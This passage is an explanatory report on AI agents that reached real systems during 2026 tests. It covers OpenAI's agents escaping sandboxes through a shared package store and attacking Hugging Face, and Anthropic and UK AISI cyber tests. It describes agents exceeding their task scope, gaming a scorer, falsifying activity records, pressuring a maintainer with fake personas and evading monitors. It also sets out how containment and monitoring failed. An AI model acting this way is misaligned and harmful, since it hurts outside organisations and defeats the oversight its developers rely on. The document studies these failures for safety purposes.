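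Forty-eight hours is also short: long enough to notice an obvious failure such as a missing database, but the pharmacy's cancelled prescriptions would have gone unnoticed for 28 days.

Off-site copies held by Railway still depend on Railway. On 20 May, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the company offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. A customer with a copy at an unrelated firm could have restarted elsewhere.

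Similar reports have continued with newer models. In July, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. We can't tell from one report how often this happens, but it suggests that the problem persists in a more capable model.

Railway has been much slower to narrow permissions. In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't delete live data. The accepted answer on the forum was that Railway had none. It suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, a kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS. Railway does offer a "viewer" level to applications that connect through a browser sign-in, but in early December 2026, more than seven months after the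 deletion, its ordinary tokens still had no limits by type of action.

The difference in pace is probably due to technical reasons. Delaying a deletion changes one operation, and customers' scripts keep working. Limiting which actions each token allows requires classifying every operation the interface offers, then persuading customers to replace their existing tokens.

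## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. About 700 agents took part over three days, unlike at PocketOS, where one agent did all the damage with a single request. OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended.

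The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events timed to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed the agents' messages and reasoning by agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

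### A test of hacking ability

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure its models' full capability, the company switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. The evaluation was therefore itself a risk, because it gave capable hacking agents few restrictions and relied on the sandbox to keep them away from other people's systems.

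Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at tasks and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The sandboxes had one opening in common. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, a package store made by the company JFrog. The store had internet access, which the agents lacked.

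| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the store during training | Had not yet noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, one team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained lasting administrator control of the store | Had not yet noticed |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Received an alert, traced it to the test and let the run continue |
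| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the break-in and rebuilt the store |
| 7–10 July | Started new runs, regained internet access and found Hugging Face credentials | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Were still active inside OpenAI's systems | Learned that Hugging Face had suffered an attack, but not who was behind it |
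| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Lost their accounts and message areas | Linked its agents to the attack |

### Warnings before the break-in

The notes began on 12 May, when an agent in training could not finish a task because it had no access to a protein database file. It left a message on the store asking others to upload the file. The next day, other agents came across such notes and added their own. They didn't have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the store, so one agent could write where the others could read.

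In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a better chance to stop the agents. Responders traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. The technical report doesn't explain why, but they may have thought strange network activity was normal during a test in which agents are supposed to hack things.

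By then, agents had created administrator accounts on the store. An agent's accounts and notes remained after it finished its task and stopped, so agents that started later could use them.

After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the route that the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. These repairs would have suited a break-in by an outsider, but they didn't change the research model. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the board and the internet access were available, and rebuilding the store didn't remove anything the model had learned in that time. The first agents in the METR and Redwood data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and around three hours later agents were on the internet again.

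OpenAI judged its own response in two documents published on the same day. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter public account, says they "should have". The record better supports "should have", because responders had identified both the message board and the route into the network two weeks before the attack.

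### From a request for help to an attack

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a new place on the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents already had the answers to the test when they attacked Hugging Face, although early reports made the attack sound like an attempt to steal them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to make a cheated answer look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

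OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check. An agent could have submitted its flag on the first day and passed, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved its score.

The technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, which is partly right. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions for about 30.

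On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters (groups of linked servers). In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, along with credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

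The agents could move this fast because they shared their results. Once a second agent had reproduced the first success and posted the result, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but only about 1,200 ever used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

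### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work without any human telling them to. One agent with a large computing budget issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also set up personal mailboxes, agreed on words for pausing and vetoing actions, and recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's chance of passing. Some agents volunteered because they thought they could no longer pass their own tasks.

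The cooperation was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then took their silence as consent. Other agents complained that their requests to pause went unanswered.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. It treated the message as authorisation, although neither agent had the authority to give it.

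A few agents refused to take part, and an objection sometimes stopped an action. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The objecting agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way into the company's servers, so any limits instilled by training applied unevenly.

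An AI search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human. None did so.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents still copied source code on 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut them out. The attack might well have gone further without this interruption, which nobody had planned as a safeguard.

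### How four conditions combined

Tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way gave the agents a reason to look for another. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, and some impossible tasks may therefore have counted as solved.

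These agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, though giving up would have done no harm. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to end up on the board, and some had budgets for several days of work. Training had also rewarded similar shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one training run, and that serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents also rose.

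The package store turned these separate efforts into a joint one, because once one agent had found a way out of the sandbox or into Hugging Face, hundreds of others could use it. Without the store, every agent would have had to find both on its own, and its discoveries would have ended with its run.

In May and June, the agents' shared login let them write to the store and gave them a starting point for taking it over. OpenAI removed that login in early July, but agents found they could still leave messages on the rebuilt store. From 10 July, they shared Hugging Face credentials with one another on the board.

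These conditions amplified one another. A persistent agent with a solvable task would probably have finished it, and an isolated agent with an impossible task would have had only its own ideas to try. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. This should help, but only if the model behaves as trained. Giving each agent its own package store, with no route to the internet, would have cut the agents off from the board regardless of what the model had learned, as long as that barrier held.

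### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked with a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigation didn't cover the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response, so it can't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the run in June.

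For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these contained only about 30% of the attack-related activity on the board. On the third visit, the investigators received a nearly complete set of transcripts and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in it. They learned only on that visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, which was one of the most worrying findings.

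Many transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* had already described this kind of unreliable analysis. The investigators also noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule that out.

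Some of the numbers are therefore more reliable than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes from a simple text search, and the count of messages comes from the board itself. The figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier that judged which agents' behaviour was part of the attack. The findings on motives rest on similar judgements, and the investigators had little time to check them.

OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They acknowledge that they want companies to keep inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

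### Shutting down and rebuilding

Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts picked out the intrusion. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no sign that the attackers had tampered with the public models and datasets that developers download from it. But when it published its account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

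Safeguards at other AI companies hindered this work. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. The weak screening that makes such models useful to criminals also allowed the staff to analyse the logs, and they did in hours work that would usually take days.

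On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still running, and some had turned to its research systems. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to the package store, using material that earlier agents had left there before their runs were ended.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents made their deepest intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, reading 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and taking control of a server in one of its research clusters.

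During the night and the following day, responders disabled 311 areas of the store agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

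OpenAI then turned from containing the servers to containing the model. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and it had locked away the files that contain them. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt every run of a given test at once, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do this in July.

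Rebuilding took longer. OpenAI removed the package store from the research environment and began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It also paused some training of its newest models. At the end of August, some research was resuming under new controls, but the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

Other organisations had repairs to make too. In late July, Willison noted that JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. Companies running their own copies of the software would have had to install the update to be protected. At Hugging Face, new credentials made the stolen ones useless, but agents had copied some private data into public datasets, and deleting it later would not help if someone had already seen it.

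Restoring trust took even longer. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details and that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. The full timeline appeared more than a month later.

### Operational failure or early loss of control

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly. It already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

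OpenAI makes similar claims for the safeguards in its commercial products. It says its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. It also says the instructions and software around its commercial models could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

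These claims are plausible, but they rest on OpenAI's own tests after the event, some of them preliminary. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors to catch actions it already knew the agents had taken. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards, though they thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI could not have left the classifiers on, because they would have blocked the work the test was meant to measure. Monitors are a better option because they can run without interfering with that work.

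Even a good monitor helps only if people act on its alerts. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, much earlier than the warning OpenAI now promises, but staff let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because it makes stopping the default, this rule may matter more than the better monitors.

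The hundredfold reduction is also less comforting when agents can share what they find. Crudely applied, it would leave seven attackers instead of 700, but only one agent had to find the credentials for the others to use them.

Some critics object to any talk of AI "going rogue". Common Dreams quoted one who said the cause was faulty rewards on a task that people had assigned. Drew Breunig's *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* similarly argued that news coverage hid the people who had trained and tested the models. This criticism is fair but incomplete. OpenAI chose to train for persistence and collaboration, and it restarted the tests. But OpenAI also instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness, and many of them recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. OpenAI is responsible for its decisions, but that doesn't make the agents' behaviour any less of a problem.

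Cotra considers the incident more serious than a badly run test. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, she compared it with publicly known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or opened an answer file. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could tamper with the monitoring and recruit newer models as the company built them.

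Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and the earlier cases are hard to compare with this one because few of them gave a thousand agents a way to communicate. Nothing in the investigation shows that the agents sought control of OpenAI for its own sake. They were trying to pass a test, but Cotra's argument doesn't require a larger goal. These agents put most of their effort into deceiving an automatic scorer and very little into deceiving people. Agents that needed to get past human investigators could use much of the same coordination.

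Others who take the incident seriously don't call it loss of control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, so the incident doesn't meet the usual definition of loss of control. But from 8 to 19 July, nobody who could have stopped them knew what they were doing, so control lapsed without the agents having to resist anyone.

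The incident can be both a failure of supervision and evidence about how the models behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called it "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the misalignment. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Poor supervision explains why the attack lasted so long, but not why hundreds of agents joined in once they found one another. Their joining in is new evidence about what such models do when supervision fails.

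The incident is strong evidence that exposure is outgrowing safeguards, but only in one place. OpenAI's models became able to defeat its sandbox before the company had extended its existing monitors to the tests that relied on that sandbox. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. If so, OpenAI's delay in extending the monitors was due more to its priorities than to surprise, and a company can change its priorities faster than it can solve an open research problem.

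One company's mistakes probably aren't the whole explanation, because others have seen similar incidents. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists disclosures by two other AI companies among the responses to the attack, and agents in tests by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also reached real systems.

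## Security tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that reached real systems

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A fourth turned up in August. From 25 to 28 July, agents in a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

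Unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents in these tests didn't have to break out of their sandboxes, because the tests were already connected to the internet, by mistake in Anthropic's case and on purpose in UK AISI's. The cases are therefore weaker evidence of hacking skill than the Hugging Face attack, but they show more clearly what models do when nothing blocks their access to outside systems.

### Seven runs among 481 million transcripts

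All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online.

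| Model | Problem in the exercise | Effect on real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of another organisation's machine and read one person's data | Used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Could not get the flag from its target | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name and took user data | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
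| Claude Mythos 5 | Needed a way into the target's systems | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Recognised a real company and stopped |

In three of the four cases, the model got stuck before it turned to outsiders, much as OpenAI's agents had gathered around tasks they couldn't solve. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run.

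In its initial search, Anthropic used AI agents to read about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have got online. The search missed a batch of runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while preparing files for METR, and it contained the Opus 4.6 case from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases again is a reasonable check on the method, but it can't show how many unknown cases the method would miss.

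The earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the January case for about seven. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either. These delays did not multiply the harm as the formula for the pharmacy would suggest, because each run ended by itself after 10 to 34 hours of work. But the Opus 4.7 runs had taken credentials, and the company had no reason to replace them while nobody knew about the theft.

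### Experiments on Claude Mythos 5

The Mythos 5 run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions, worried Anthropic most. The model got online early and decided to publish a malicious package that it expected the fictional company to install. It soon noticed signs that the internet was real, and wrote that publishing the package would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". In its next step, it dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks correctly showed the year 2026, which it took for a staged date.

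The package stayed online for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Mythos 5 treated the companies' scanners as scripted characters in the exercise.

To test whether the model could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run.

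The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies were asked the question directly and the original was not. The original did not address the question in 27% of its actions, but that explains only part of the gap. In another 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, a view the copies reached at most 21% of the time.

Anthropic also asked the model at many points in the record whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on the package, the model answered that they might up to about 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, it almost never gave that answer, although more evidence that the internet was real had accumulated.

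Other experiments replayed the run from an earlier point after changing what the model could see. Adding realistic details, such as genuine certificates, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of these replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

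Reminding the model which systems were in scope became less effective within a few steps. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% with one step between the reminder and the harmful action, and in 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This suggests that a rule written at the start of a long run is unreliable, though Anthropic tested gaps of at most three steps, so the effect over hundreds is unknown. Repeating the rule takes little effort, while blocking network access takes more but doesn't become less effective during the run.

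Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as at most a weak hint that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The research model needed a way to end a broken task without a penalty. When Anthropic told it how to do this, it gave up in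 every replay within four steps of finding its target offline.

### Why Anthropic revised its account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around the model.) It argued that the models had attacked real targets because they had been told, and believed, that the targets were part of the exercise. It was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it knew about, had stopped by itself.

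By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models themselves had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness. They read evidence selectively, in a way that justified carrying on, and were willing to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. The agent's "confession" at PocketOS raised the same problem.

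The research model backed off in the original run after recognising a real company, but that outcome looks lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, though it may have stopped later in some of the others.

The later account is more convincing, though the earlier one had some basis. Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But a wrong setting can't explain why models behave so differently under it. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a similar fault, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third.

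### The UK test, where internet access was deliberate

UK AISI gave its agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it. Like OpenAI, it switched off the developers' classifiers. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs.

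Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Both models took the same test, but the actions occurred in only ten runs, too few to say much about either rate.

In the worst incident, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created several fake people to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a far larger scale on their message board. Anthropic had found neither concealment nor cooperation in its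 own four incidents, but that finding doesn't hold for Mythos 5 in general.

The institute ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on the morning of 28 July. OpenAI, by comparison, took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests. But the unsanctioned activity in the institute's runs had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the test itself. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the runs might have continued for longer.

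As in the other incidents, the task was hard and partly broken. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the task's scope. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. It says that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it didn't reconsider that risk quickly enough as models improved.

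*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for UK AISI, examined the worst run. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read, software replaces the older part with a summary. The investigators added up to 16 statements to that summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue against simulated systems. With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 went on attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs, yet when the investigators paused it and asked, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked or prepared to attack in three of 25 runs.

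This looks stricter than Anthropic's finding, where one plain statement stopped the original plan. Where the warning appeared probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the newest result, while the UK investigators put theirs in a summary of past work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to drift away from it. The effect of the scope reminder had also faded within a few steps.

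The investigators' best evidence of bias is that the models' mistakes all favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Ordinary confusion should sometimes produce mistakes in the other direction. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5's most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file.

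Other companies have had similar incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Meta disclosed one in August, involving an outside company's cyber test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model, and that Google disclosed in September that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. With Anthropic and OpenAI, that makes four developers whose models attacked real targets, so the incidents are hard to attribute to one company's carelessness.

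### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

These tests ran without the protections that customers get. To test whether this matters, Anthropic has run its safeguards over the records of the three incidents it studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against cyber misuse | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
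| Claude Code's classifier for risky actions | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The objection is a good one for ordinary products. The misuse classifiers were triggered almost immediately, mainly because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic showed the classifiers only the actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in every run, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

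The other rows are less reassuring. Claude Code's classifier allowed most of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and, like the model, wrongly accepted that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, though, because the research model's own words revealed what it was doing.

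iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 without the classifiers to invited users for defensive security work. Tests of hacking ability run without them too, as OpenAI's did, so those tests depend entirely on containment and monitoring for safety. Anthropic says that the monitors it has built since then, which can block an action as it happens, catch these behaviours reliably. It already knew about the incidents when it tuned those monitors, as OpenAI did when it tuned its own.

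### What testing before release had missed

Anthropic audits every model's behaviour before release, but the audits gave no warning of anything this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no solution within its scope. Outside testing did not fill this gap either. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 before its release in June, but its 38 hard software tasks measured whether the model could do advanced research and engineering, which a model can do well whether or not it respects limits.

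The audits did pick up a faint sign. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a blocked task. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic usually saw between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

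Anthropic now says removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. A version trained with more of the exercises averaged 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The choice was defensible given the numbers available at the time, but the audits were too imprecise to distinguish a trivial difference from an important one. When a safety test is inconclusive, developers tend to choose the more convenient option.

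Both organisations have since built simulations of the incidents and tested newer models in them. UK AISI used 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful act in a hacking exercise, and separately counted attempts to leave a sandbox during ordinary programming work.

| Model | Severe harm, Anthropic's hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox, Anthropic | Malicious code sent to an outsider, UK AISI |
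|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

All three tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.1 still fails in a third of the runs in one column and in one run out of 300 in another. The rates differ partly because Anthropic counts more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure predicts how often the model would do such things at work. The sandbox column shows that Mythos 5's behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises.

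The improvement also doesn't hold for every newer model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the UK scenarios, compared with 7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might have acted differently with real ones.

### Better scores from models that suspect a test

A test can exaggerate the danger if the model decides its surroundings are fake and treats harmful actions as harmless, or understate it if the model decides someone is checking its conduct and behaves better than usual. Mythos 5 mainly showed suspicion that its surroundings were fake. It wrote in only 2% of the UK runs that it might be in a test of its alignment. The newer Claude models raised this possibility far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether those models behave better or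 have just become better at recognising the test.

Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and misbehaves in two of the four runs where it suspects nothing. The reported rate is 2%, which is also the true rate if suspicion has no effect on the model. If suspicion prevents misbehaviour, the rate in real work could be 50%. Interpreting the reported rate therefore requires knowing how much suspicion changes behaviour.

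Anthropic's staff use interpretability tools to judge whether a model privately treated an audit as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, in size or even in direction. That objection seems right, because 43% is high enough that good scores from newer models need such an estimate beside them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the chance that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

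Some of the improvement is probably real. Anthropic trained two versions of the same half-trained model, and the one given more training exercises reasoned with less bias, so the exercises appear to have an effect. However, Anthropic measured this effect in simulated scenarios too.

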